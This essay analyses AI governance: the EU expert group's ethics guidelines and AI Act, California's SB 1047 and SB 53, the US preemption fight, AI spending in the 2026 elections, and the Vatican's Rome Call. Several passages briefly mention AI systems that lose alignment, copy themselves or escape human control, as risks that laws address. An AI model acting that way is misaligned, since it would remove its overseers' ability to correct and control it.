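Metzinger told Klöver and Fanta that he and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the online retailer Zalando, had the job of defining "red lines", things that nobody in Europe should ever do with AI. After several workshops they proposed a list that included research on autonomous weapons, the scoring of citizens as in China, automatic identification by facial recognition, and AI systems that conceal what they are. He said industry members then pressed for the term "red lines" to be removed from the whole document, and it was. Another member, Ursula Pachl of the European consumer organisation BEUC, named Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, head of the trade association Digitaleurope, as the person responsible for the removal. Bonefeld-Dahl declined to comment.

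The drafts support part of this account. According to *EU presents draft AI ethical guidelines*, by the law firm Freshfields, a leaked early version had a "Red Lines" section listing applications that "should not happen on EU-territory". In the High-Level Expert Group on AI's *Draft Ethics Guidelines*, released for public comment in December 2018, that section had become "critical concerns", with a note that members had not agreed how far the listed items were concerns at all. Elsewhere, the same chapter kept one flat prohibition, that citizens "should never be subject to systematic scoring by government". The section on concerns was milder and recommended letting people opt out of scoring.

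The drafts show that the wording softened, but not who softened it. The only evidence for that is the accounts of Metzinger and Pachl, who had both lost the argument. Their accounts agree, though, and describe behavior one would expect from a trade association, so they are probably right about the red lines.

The other big deletion was a section of the December draft on long-term risks, including conscious machines and AI that improves itself until it "might lose alignment with human values". Only a footnote remained. Industry does not explain this deletion. Klöver and Fanta report that the ethicist Virginia Dignum and the philosopher Luciano Floridi threatened to leave the group if the section stayed. Smuha says that members argued about these risks until the last hour of the last meeting, and that on the most controversial points they often did not divide by professional background. The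 mathematician Olle Häggström, who had helped Metzinger to write material that the group rejected, wrote in a blog post (Häggström (2019), in *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*) that he shared Metzinger's disappointment.

### Was it ethics washing?

Metzinger accused industry of ethics washing, by which he meant using ethical debates to buy time, and Häggström endorsed the charge. In a newspaper article excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, Metzinger called the guidelines "lukewarm, short-sighted and deliberately vague". He also thought the phrase "trustworthy AI" was nonsense, because only people can be trustworthy and robust AI will just help an untrustworthy company behave badly more effectively. But he considered the text the best in the world on its subject and signed it. No member wrote a dissenting opinion, though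 the rules allowed it.

Smuha answers that critics who wanted a law were blaming the wrong people, because the Commission had asked for non-binding guidelines and an expert group has no power to make law. The draft drew more than 500 public comments. Some commenters complained that it confused ethics with law, and a small team of members went through it to separate the two. The final text is explicitly not intended to replace regulation. It also treats some rights as absolute, and a system that cannot avoid violating them "should not proceed in that form". This is close to a red line, but the text names no system and leaves the developer to judge whether the provision applies.

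She also argues that no faction could impose its views, because the group worked by consensus. That is true, but consensus also lets any large faction block what it dislikes. The rules provided for a vote if consensus failed, and industry members held half the seats, so they could not have lost a simple-majority vote if they voted together.

Her stronger evidence is the group's June 2019 recommendations to governments, which called for exploring binding rules on the "critical concerns". They also raised the possibility of compulsory audits and advance checks for systems with a significant impact on people's lives. Boing Boing's *EU expert panel calls for a ban on AI-based risk-scoring* (2019) reported that the group now wanted a ban on mass citizen scoring. With the same corporate members, the group had restored one of the lost red lines within three months. Fanny Hidvegi, a member from the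 digital-rights organisation Access Now, still found the new document too vague about red lines and enforcement.

Some evidence supports the charge of delay. In November 2018, the group suspended its talks on legislation because it feared missing the deadline for the guidelines. Klöver and Fanta point out that this suited Digitaleurope, which saw little need for stricter laws.

The suspension caused a delay of some months, but the Commission took far longer than that. Its new president, Ursula von der Leyen, had promised to propose legislation within her first 100 days, but in February 2020 the Commission published only a discussion paper. In *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics*, published in Tagesspiegel Background, Metzinger and another member of the group, Mark Coeckelbergh, complained that the Commission had not consulted the group and that the ethicists had been "nothing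 but a fig leaf". Yet they praised the discussion paper's plan to check AI systems before sale, which became the core of the Act. The ethicists also had a modest stake of their own, since the group had recommended 720 university chairs in AI ethics and Metzinger's slides proposed spending 12.5% of the investment on an ethics hub and a teaching network.

### From advice to law

The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and it entered into force on 1 August 2024. Recital 27 is one of the law's introductory paragraphs, which explain its purpose but create no duties by themselves. It lists the group's seven requirements as non-binding principles and recommends them as a basis for voluntary codes of conduct.

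The Act's articles on "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, are better evidence of the guidelines' influence. They require developers to control the quality of their data and check it for bias, keep records, explain the system to its users, allow human oversight, and make the system accurate and robust. The Commission said in the memorandum attached to its 2021 proposal that it had derived these requirements from the group's guidelines, which more than 350 organisations had tried out. Of the guidelines' requirements, the Act does least to enforce environmental well-being, which it leaves mostly to voluntary codes.

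The memorandum added that many diligent companies already met the requirements. A former congressional staffer similarly told Wei and colleagues that large companies like laws that require what they already do. The red lines were a harder test, because a ban can end a line of business.

| Lost red line | December 2018 draft | AI Act of 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Citizen scoring | A concern; people should be able to opt out | Banned for public and private bodies if it leads to unjustified or disproportionate treatment, or to bad treatment in an unrelated setting |
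| Identification by facial recognition | A concern; no one should presume consent | Police may not use it live in public places, with exceptions such as finding missing people or preventing a terrorist attack |
| Covert AI systems | A concern; people should know, or be able to find out, that they are dealing with a machine | No ban, but a duty to tell people unless it is obvious |
| Autonomous weapons | A concern; the group backed Parliament's call for a common legal position | Outside the Act, which exempts military uses |

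Only the ban on social scoring became law nearly intact, and the final Act extended it beyond the public authorities covered by the Commission's proposal. Governments did more than companies to weaken the ban on facial recognition. In June 2023 Parliament voted to ban live identification in public places outright, but the member states insisted on exceptions for their police. The military exemption also protects governments, which keep control of national security under the EU treaties. Metzinger and Coeckelbergh had asked in 2020 whether the arms industry was behind the Commission's silence on weapons, but they offered no evidence.

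Long-term risks also reappeared in the Act. It requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, and a recital mentions models that copy themselves or escape human control. The success of ChatGPT is more likely to have prompted these provisions than the section on long-term risks that the expert group had deleted four years earlier.

Much of the Act has other origins. Its system of checks before sale comes from EU product-safety law, which covers toys, lifts and medical devices, and its main legal basis is the EU's power to keep national laws from fragmenting the single market. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights and its data-protection law already limited what companies and governments could do with personal data. Campaigners also demanded bans. An open letter from EDRi (2021), a network of digital-rights groups, called for limits on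 social scoring and for a ban or moratorium on automated border control until independent assessors had checked it against human rights law. The Commission's proposal contained four bans. Parliament pushed for more, including bans on emotion recognition at work and on some predictive policing, and the final Act contained eight. It classed border control systems as high-risk instead of banning them. Companies, including OpenAI, lobbied throughout the process.

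The EU would probably have regulated AI without the expert group, much as Britain would have regulated embryo research without the Warnock committee. The group supplied most of the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Its influence on the Act's bans is harder to establish because campaigners and members of the European Parliament also wanted them.

### Mittelstadt's comparison with medicine

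The December draft took four of its five principles from medical ethics: do good, do no harm, respect autonomy and be just. The philosopher Brent Mittelstadt thought this borrowing was falsely reassuring. In *Principles Alone Cannot Guarantee Ethical AI* (2019), he argued that such principles work in medicine because institutions support them, and that AI development lacked four of these supports.

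One difference between medicine and AI development is that doctors and patients both want the patient to get well. Doctors also have a fiduciary duty, a legal obligation to put the patient's interests first. AI developers work for companies that answer to shareholders, and the AI Act creates no such duty towards the people their systems affect.

Medicine also has a long professional history, with oaths and codes that describe what a good doctor does. AI developers come from many disciplines and need no licence to practise. Mittelstadt suggested licensing those who work on high-risk systems, but the Act regulates products and companies rather than the profession.

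Hospitals have ethics committees, review boards and other proven ways to apply principles to cases, but AI developers had few proven ways to turn "fairness" into a design. The AI Act leaves much of the work of translating principles into design to European standards bodies, whose standards were late.

Finally, a negligent doctor can be sued or lose the right to practise, while a developer who ignored a code of ethics usually faced no consequences. The Act makes its greatest difference here, because a company that breaks one of its bans risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. However, developers of most stand-alone high-risk systems check their own compliance before sale.

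Mittelstadt also explains how 52 people with conflicting interests could sign the same document. Words like "fairness" are abstract enough for everyone to accept, and people start to disagree when someone proposes to forbid something, which is roughly what happened with the red lines.

The legal scholar Elettra Bietti warned against drawing too strong a conclusion from such failures. In *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing* (2020), she accepted that companies misuse ethics, but argued that many critics had come to equate ethics with corporate self-regulation and dismiss it altogether, which she called "ethics bashing". She saw moral philosophy as a way of examining reasons, including the reasons for laws, and argued that its worth depends on how and where people practise it.

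The ban on social scoring supports Bietti's point. Schools grade pupils and banks score borrowers, so legislators had to decide what makes some scoring wrong. They decided that no one should suffer in one part of life for unrelated conduct in another, a moral judgement that no product-safety rule would have supplied. Bietti's point is compatible with Mittelstadt's, since he claims in his title only that principles *alone* are not enough. The Act supports him on enforcement, but it gives less support to the view that the ethical debate was a waste of time.

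### The Digital Omnibus

Most of the high-risk requirements were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them as part of a package of changes called the Digital Omnibus. The amending law entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the deadline, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

| Provision | Old date | New date |
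|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone high-risk systems, including those used in hiring, education, credit and policing | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Machine-readable marking of AI-generated content, for systems already on the market | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |

Besides introducing delays, the Omnibus widened the enforcement role of the AI Office, a part of the Commission, and gave companies more scope to process personal data to detect bias, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The second change brings two of the expert group's requirements, privacy and fairness, into conflict. The law also added two bans, which apply from 2 December 2026, on AI that produces child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an unofficial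 guide, counts ten bans, up from eight, and finds that the law rolled back nothing already in force.

The bans remain and have grown in number, but the requirements that came most directly from the expert group are not yet binding. They will first apply more than eight and a half years after the group published them.

Industry had asked for the delay. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, called for a two-year pause. Some governments also wanted one, and von der Leyen was campaigning to simplify EU rules to improve competitiveness. BEUC, Pachl's organisation, published a joint letter defending the Act. The Commission justified the delay by saying that the technical standards were not ready. This was true, and companies cannot follow standards that don't exist. But missing standards justify a delay only until they arrive,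 and the companies' request may still have influenced the decision.

### A study that counts signs of capture

Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) take a harsher view in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, a study from Trinity College Dublin's AI Accountability Lab. They found 249 signs of corporate influence in 100 news articles. Drawing on earlier reports, they write in their introduction that the Commission "uncritically adopted" the industry's call to simplify the Act.

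The researchers first drew up a list of 27 mechanisms of capture, from lobbying and bribery to ethics washing. They tested it on 25 articles from a collection they had made with colleagues. They then applied it to 75 Reuters articles from three periods between October 2023 and March 2025, around the final negotiations on the AI Act and the international AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France. Two people coded each article separately and settled their differences by discussion. Before discussion, their choices of mechanisms matched exactly for 21 articles, overlapped partly for 44, and had nothing in common for 35.

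Trinity College Dublin's press release *Big AI’s control of narrative and regulation poses significant threat* (2026) names "narrative capture" as one of the two most common types. This means influencing how people talk about regulation so that rules seem unnecessary, excessive or obsolete. The argument that regulation stifles innovation appeared in 16 of the 100 articles, and complaints about red tape appeared in 15. The other common type was evading existing law, such as privacy or copyright law.

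How Birhane and colleagues chose articles affected their results a good deal. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the articles from their own collection but in only 3% of those from Reuters. A bigger problem is that their definition of narrative capture could include a company correctly pointing out that a rule is excessive. They acknowledge that they did not measure how much capture occurs or whether the mechanisms changed any regulation, though they still urge policymakers to treat capture as an emergency. Their Reuters sample ends eight months before the Commission proposed the Omnibus, so it cannot show whether lobbying caused the delay.

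## California's AI safety bills and the fight over federal preemption

The United States had no counterpart to the EU's AI Act, so the first serious attempt to set binding rules for its *frontier developers*, the companies that train the most capable AI models, came from California. In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 to prevent AI from causing disasters. The legislature passed it in August, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. Exactly a year later he signed SB 53, a weaker bill by Wiener. Between the veto and the signing, the US House of Representatives voted to stop states from enforcing AI laws for ten years, but the Senate rejected the proposal 99 to 1.

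### SB 1047 and the duty of reasonable care

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered only models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations at a cost of more than $100 million. It addressed extreme harms, including mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage. It also addressed casualties or damage on that scale caused by a model that acted with little supervision and did something that would be a serious crime if a person did it.

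Before training such a model, a developer would have had to secure it against theft, be able to shut it down promptly, and write a safety protocol describing its tests. Before releasing the model, the developer would have had to assess whether it could cause or materially enable one of these harms, and the bill would have banned release if the risk was unreasonable. From 2026, an outside auditor would have checked compliance every year.

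The developer made its own judgement, and no official had to approve a model, unlike under the licensing Altman had requested in 2023. A court might later find that the developer had not taken reasonable care, the ordinary standard in lawsuits over accidents. Among other things, the court could consider whether the developer's protocol was worse than its competitors'.

The bill also had a safeguard against regulatory capture. A new Board of Frontier Models would have approved changes to the computing thresholds. One of its nine seats was for the AI industry, but no member could have a financial interest in a company the board regulated, so the seat could not have gone to an executive of OpenAI or Google.

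Wiener called the bill a "commonsense measure" that put into law commitments large AI companies had already made, according to ASIS International's *California’s Legislature Passes Major AI Regulation to Implement Safety, Security Measures*. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) opened its analysis with a letter from current and former employees of frontier companies, who warned of "the loss of control of autonomous AI systems potentially resulting in human extinction". The AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported the bill, as did Elon Musk, whose company xAI would have had to comply with it.

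The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's three sponsors, is an example of how hard it is to find a campaigner with no stake in the outcome. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the related Center for AI Safety, had co-founded a company that tests AI models and might have gained from compulsory audits. After critics pointed this out, he gave up his shares.

OpenAI, Google, Meta and Andreessen's investment firm all opposed the bill. OpenAI argued that the bill would drive engineers out of California and that the federal government should set the rules for frontier models. Some critics worried that the bill would harm open-source models, because a developer can't shut down copies that other people have downloaded. The final text addressed that objection by limiting the shutdown duty to copies under the developer's control, but it still left developers open to lawsuits over what others did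 with their models.

In July 2024 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, asked for a weaker bill that would drop a planned state agency and let the state seek penalties only after harm had occurred. Wiener accepted some of these changes, and the final text reserved the heaviest fines for violations that had caused harm or an imminent threat. Anthropic then told Newsom that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", but said it was not certain.

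### Newsom's veto

Newsom wrote in his veto message that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored how a model was used, so it would impose strict standards on large models even for trivial tasks but none on small models that made critical decisions or handled sensitive data. He agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but he wanted rules based more firmly on evidence.

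He then asked a group of academics and policy experts to supply that basis. Its leaders were the computer scientists Fei-Fei Li of Stanford and Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's supreme court. Li had argued against SB 1047 in print, and Andreessen's firm was an investor in her start-up, World Labs. Wei and colleagues' interviewees had ties like this in mind when they spoke of academic capture. Yet the group's final report, in June 2025, called for companies to publish more about their safety practices, for whistleblower protections, and for a system for reporting incidents.

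SB 53 "adopts key elements" of that report, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). But Newsom's main objection to SB 1047, that its scope was too narrow, also applies to SB 53. The new law uses the same computing threshold and imposes most of its requirements only on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so it leaves out even more of the smaller developers. According to the findings in the California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025), smaller developers' models may one day pose catastrophic risks, and the state may then need another law. If narrow scope had been the decisive problem, Newsom should have vetoed SB 53 too, so the size of the burden on companies better explains why he vetoed one bill and signed the other.

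### What California dropped

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called SB 53 "much narrower than its predecessor" and "very light-touch".

| Provision | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | More than 10^26 operations and $100 million in training, or a costly adaptation of such a model | More than 10^26 operations; most duties only for developers with revenue above $500 million |
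| Harms | Mass casualties, or at least $500 million of damage | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, from one incident |
| Safety duty | Take reasonable care; no release if the risk is unreasonable | Publish a safety framework and follow it |
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut down models it controls | None |
| Audits | Yearly, by an outside auditor | None, but developers must disclose their use of outside evaluators |
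| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury |
| Whistleblowers | Protects employees, contractors and unpaid safety advisers | Protects employees who work on the most serious safety risks |
| Liability and penalties | Up to 10% of the cost of training computation for a first harmful violation and 30% for later ones, plus damages | Up to $1 million per violation |

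The biggest cut was to liability. Under SB 1047, a developer that spent $1 billion on computation to train a model and then committed a violation that led to a disaster could have owed a penalty of up to $100 million, or $300 million for a repeat violation, plus damages. SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for any company subject to it.

The change to incident reports matters more than one would guess from the number of hours. SB 1047 required a report if someone stole a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and the theft demonstrably raised the risk of a disaster. SB 53 counts a theft as a critical incident only if it results in death or injury, by which point a warning is of limited use.

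SB 53 usefully makes voluntary commitments binding, because the attorney general can sue a large developer that breaks its own published framework. The weakness is that the company writes the framework and can change it, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

Outside audits nearly survived. A July 2025 version of SB 53 would have required them from 2030, but the legislature removed them in September.

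According to the California Legislature's analysis, the bill's sponsors were again advocacy groups: Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project. Wiener had changed his pitch. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* quotes his announcement of the bill's expansion, in which he spoke of transparency and trust but also of the need to "accelerate" AI development. Trade associations still opposed it. OpenAI asked Newsom to treat companies as compliant with California's rules if they had signed up to federal or European ones.

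### Was Anthropic's support for SB 53 regulatory capture?

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, three weeks before Newsom signed it. In October, David Sacks, President Donald Trump's adviser on AI, accused the company of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and said it was damaging start-ups.

The revenue threshold makes it hard to believe that Anthropic supported the law to shut out competitors. A start-up with sales below $500 million is exempt from most of the law, while Anthropic, with revenue in the billions, must obey all of it. The exemption even covers some of the rivals Anthropic has most reason to fear, young laboratories with billions of dollars from investors and almost no sales.

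The evidence better supports a milder charge, that Anthropic backed a bill that suited its business. Anthropic said that SB 53 would formalise practices that it and other leading developers already followed. The law therefore cost Anthropic very little, and it stopped established competitors from quietly abandoning those practices to save money. A former congressional staffer had described this strategy to Wei and colleagues. Anthropic also sells its models partly on their reputation for safety, and a law that makes every large developer publish its safety framework helps customers compare developers.

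Anthropic was consistent on the two bills. It asked for SB 1047 to be scaled back, hesitantly supported the amended version, and then openly endorsed its successor, SB 53, which had no audit requirement, shutdown requirement or serious liability. Under Wei and colleagues' broad definition, this would count as regulatory capture if industry pressure had left the public with a worse law. But Newsom had already vetoed SB 1047, the stronger bill, and much of the pressure on him came from Anthropic's competitors.

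Shen and Lim note in *Landmark laws for AI transparency* that Anthropic also said it would have preferred a federal law. In his signing statement, Newsom offered the law as a model for other states in the absence of "a comprehensive federal framework", according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. New York passed a similar law, the RAISE Act.

### The ten-year moratorium

On 22 May 2025 the House passed Trump's tax and spending bill by 215 votes to 214, with a clause to bar states from enforcing most laws on AI for ten years. The clause took up a few lines of an enormous budget bill, so the vote is poor evidence of what members thought about AI. The Republican Marjorie Taylor Greene said afterwards that she had not known the clause was there and would have voted against the bill if she had.

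In the Senate, Ted Cruz rewrote the clause so that states would risk losing federal money for broadband if they regulated AI. On 29 June he agreed a compromise with Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee. It cut the ban to five years and exempted laws on children's online safety and on the use of people's voices and likenesses, as long as they did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. Blackburn abandoned the deal a day later. She said it could let technology companies keep exploiting "kids, creators, and conservatives", and she joined the Democrat Maria Cantwell in an amendment to remove the clause. The Senate passed the amendment by 99 votes to 1 before dawn on 1 July.

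The opposition was smaller than the margin suggests, because Cruz himself voted for removal once he had lost. The Democrats and their allies held 47 seats and needed only four Republicans. Josh Hawley and several other Republicans had already objected, and once Blackburn changed her mind, there was no hope of keeping the rest united.

### The Baptists and the bootleggers

The moral opponents of preemption, the "Baptists" in Yandle's theory, included Southern Baptist and other evangelical leaders, who wrote to Washington opposing it. Catholic bishops, whose church was making AI a subject of papal teaching, did the same. Child-safety groups such as Common Sense Media campaigned alongside them. None of these groups had an AI product to sell. Their moral case was also easy to explain. States were beginning to regulate chatbots that children treat as friends, and the moratorium would have suspended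 such laws without replacing them with a federal one.

Some of what religious leaders wrote about AI that spring concerned the technology itself rather than preemption. In May 2025, the evangelical ministers Johnnie Moore and Samuel Rodriguez sent Trump an open letter welcoming AI tools that could cure diseases and opposing the building of smarter-than-human machines that nobody could control. A reader could agree with the whole letter and still want a single national law.

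Other opponents had more obvious stakes. Forty state attorneys general signed a letter against the moratorium, and 17 Republican governors sent another. They were defending their states' powers as well as their residents. The music industry wanted to keep Tennessee's ELVIS Act, a 2024 law that protects singers against AI imitations of their voices. The industry, which employs many of Blackburn's constituents, comes closest to the bootlegger's role because it would lose money if the law were blocked.

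Blackburn was the decisive senator, and her explanation is the best evidence of what moved her. "Kids" was the child-safety groups' argument, "creators" was the music industry's, and "conservatives" referred to the complaint that technology companies suppress right-wing opinions. She did not mention the churches. Their letters probably helped to make opposition respectable among Republicans, who might have ignored the same objection from a consumer group. The moratorium would very likely have failed without the letters, but it is less certain that it would have failed without the governors and Blackburn.

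The influence of the child-safety argument is easier to see. Cruz had to exempt child-safety laws in his compromise, and the White House made the same exception when it took up preemption five months later.

### The executive order of December 2025

Republican leaders tried to attach preemption to the annual defence bill in late 2025 but gave up after another round of objections. On 11 December Trump signed an executive order instead. A president can't repeal state laws, so the order directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered onerous. States with listed laws could lose some federal broadband funding. The order also directed Trump's advisers to draft a bill for a "minimally burdensome" national framework that would override state AI laws except those on child safety, data centres and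 states' own purchases of AI.

For developers, this was a much weaker result than the moratorium. A state law stays in force until a court strikes it down or Congress overrides it. The threat of a lawsuit or a loss of funding may still have discouraged some legislatures from passing new laws.

### The case for one national rule

Someone can support AI regulation and still accept the industry's argument for preemption. A developer trains one model and sells it everywhere, and training a separate one for each state would be impractical. If states disagree about what the model must do, the strictest large state in effect sets the rules for the whole country, including people who can't vote there. Companies must also follow hundreds of bills that define the same terms differently, and the cost falls hardest on small firms. If the danger is a biological weapon or a loss of control over AI, it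 is a matter of national security, which is the federal government's job.

These are good arguments for a federal law but much weaker ones for the 2025 moratorium, which would have removed the state laws first and left Congress to replace them later, if ever. State rules on frontier safety also varied less than the number of bills suggests, since New York had largely followed California. California itself accepts the principle of preemption, because SB 53 stops the state's cities and counties from passing new rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk.

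Much of the dispute is about what states should get in return for giving up their power to regulate AI. Public First Action, a campaign group that Anthropic funds, opposes preemption "without a strong federal standard", according to Axios' *Anthropic pours $20 million into AI policy fight* (2026).

In 2026 members of Congress began to offer federal requirements for AI companies in exchange for preemption. A draft bill by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, released on 4 June, would have suspended state laws on AI development for three years. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that the draft also required twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, whereas California had given up on requiring audits. House Democrats still rejected the draft within hours, and labour unions and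 consumer advocates objected too. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quotes a safety group's complaint that it did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI".

Senate negotiators went further in September. According to a Reuters report recounted in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), their draft would have overridden state AI laws, but it would also have imposed a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models. These safety provisions are closer to what Altman asked for in 2023 than to anything in SB 53. Neither draft had become law by early December 2026, when dozens of other AI bills were before Congress.

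In May 2025 the House offered the states nothing in exchange for preemption. Sixteen months later, the Senate's negotiators were offering to give the federal government a power that even SB 1047 would not have given California.

### Money in the 2026 elections

Both sides also tried to influence the elections of the legislators who would decide the issue, mostly through super PACs. These political committees can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with candidates.

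Leading the Future, which wants light regulation and one national standard, began in August 2025 with about $100 million. Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz each gave it $25 million, according to federal filings reviewed in *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave another $25 million.

The opposing network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. Its nonprofit arm, Public First Action, told Axios at the end of June 2026 that it had raised more than $80 million. Anthropic gave it $20 million in February and another $20 million in July. When the first gift became public, Reuters' *Anthropic to donate $20 million to US political group backing AI regulation* (2026) described it as money to back candidates. Anthropic (2026) says that both gifts were for public education and policy work and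 "cannot be used to influence the election of any candidate". The restriction is weaker than it seems, because a group whose educational work is already funded can ask its other donors to fund campaigns. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also gave the network $1 million, according to Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026).

AI super PACs together spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. By Sledge's count, the two networks put $50.7 million into primaries, and about two fifths of that went to the Democratic primary for New York's 12th district. Alex Bores, a co-author of the RAISE Act, lost that primary to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future spent more than $8 million without getting a nominee who opposed regulation.

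The table covers that primary and the more competitive November races, with figures from Sataua and from White's *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (2026).

| Race | Leading the Future | Public First | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York 12th, Democratic primary | $8.1 million against Bores | About $15 million for Bores | Bores lost |
| South Carolina, Senate | $4.8 million for Darline Graham (R), jointly with a pro-data-centre PAC | – | Graham lost |
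| Montana 1st | $590,000 for Aaron Flint (R) | – | Flint lost |
| North Carolina 1st | $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (R), in her primary | – | Buckhout lost |
| Florida 25th | $260,000 for Jared Moskowitz (D) | $857,000 for Scott Singer (R) | Moskowitz won |
| Alabama 2nd | – | $960,000 for Rhett Marques (R), in his primary | Marques lost |
| Colorado 8th | – | $600,000 against Gabe Evans (R) | Evans lost |
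| Nebraska, Senate | – | $274,000 for Pete Ricketts (R) | Ricketts won |

White gives a lower figure for the AI money behind Graham, nearly $4.1 million. Graham's opponent, Annie Andrews, mocked her for this support by calling her "Data Center Darline".

*AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". The table gives that claim little support. Democrats won control of both chambers, and every Republican in these November races except Ricketts lost, regardless of which network paid for the advertisements. Leading the Future also spent most of its general-election money on safe seats, which its candidates would have won anyway.

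Voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures on the same day, but their views on AI safety law are less clear. *AISN #85* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) cites a poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, though more named government corruption and the cost of living. Hiscott and Hendrycks write that it is unclear how strongly AI affected the result, even though Hendrycks had reason to claim the election as a mandate for regulation, since his organisation's sister group sponsored SB 1047.

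## The Vatican, from the Rome Call to Magnifica Humanitas

Catholic bishops opposed the moratorium in Washington. Their church began its work on AI policy in February 2020 by inviting technology companies to sign a pledge. By May 2026, Pope Leo XIV was telling governments that appeals to ethics were not enough and that they had to make laws. The Church sells no AI, although it runs hospitals and schools that buy it, so its call for regulation is about as clearly ethics-driven as any. It is harder to say whether any legislator has acted because of it.

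### The Rome Call for AI Ethics

On 28 February 2020 the Pontifical Academy for Life, the Vatican's advisory body on bioethics, signed the Rome Call for AI Ethics with Microsoft, IBM, the Italian government and the Food and Agriculture Organization of the United Nations (FAO). Rome Call for AI Ethics' *The Call for AI Ethics was signed in Rome* (2022) describes the signatories' aim as promoting "algor-ethics", the ethical use of AI as defined by six principles. Microsoft had already published its own six principles in *The Future Computed* (2018), a book on AI and society, and the two lists match almost item for item.

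| Rome Call, 2020 | What it requires | Microsoft, 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | People can get an explanation of what an AI system does | Transparency |
| Inclusion | Developers consider everyone's needs, so that all can benefit | Inclusiveness |
| Responsibility | Those who design and deploy AI act responsibly and openly | Accountability |
| Impartiality | No one creates bias or acts on it | Fairness |
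| Reliability | Systems work reliably | Reliability and safety |
| Security and privacy | Systems are secure and respect users' privacy | Privacy and security |

IBM likewise says its own Principles for Trust and Transparency contain the six principles. So neither company had to accept anything new to sign. The Vatican may even have taken the wording from the companies, though by 2020 dozens of organisations had published lists of principles, and most were similar.

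Under Rome Call for AI Ethics' *The call*, signatories "commit to follow and comply with" the principles. The pledge has no inspectors, complaints procedure or penalties. Archbishop Vincenzo Paglia, then the academy's president, said at the signing that joining would affect companies' costs, but nobody was assigned to check whether it did. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, said in The Wall Street Journal's *Vatican Advisory Group Issues Call for AI Ethics* (2020) that his signature affirmed a commitment to develop AI "with a clear focus on ethical issues". On the first anniversary, in remarks published by the FAO, he credited the Call with helping to promote a "thoughtful, respectful and inclusive conversation", almost exactly what he had said on the day he signed.

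Facial recognition is the most promising candidate for a real effect of the Rome Call, but signing the Call probably doesn't explain why IBM and Microsoft restricted their sales. The Call singled out facial recognition as a technology that needed new forms of regulation. In June 2020, less than four months after both companies signed, IBM told Congress that it no longer sold general-purpose facial recognition software, and Microsoft said it would not sell such software to American police until a national law governed its use. A police officer in Minneapolis had murdered George Floyd two weeks earlier, and IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, wrote to Congress about racial justice and police reform, citing IBM's own principles. Amazon, which had not signed the Call, suspended police use of its software for a year in the same week. Fortune (2020) had named it among the large companies "notably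 absent" from the Call.

Fortune also noted that Microsoft and IBM belonged to the Partnership on AI, an industry-backed group that some critics accused of using its influence to weaken regulation. The Rome Call was open to a similar suspicion of ethics washing, since a company could sign it without changing its practices. But the document called for regulation as well as principles, so a signatory that lobbied against every proposed law would have contradicted its own pledge, although no one had the authority to enforce that pledge.

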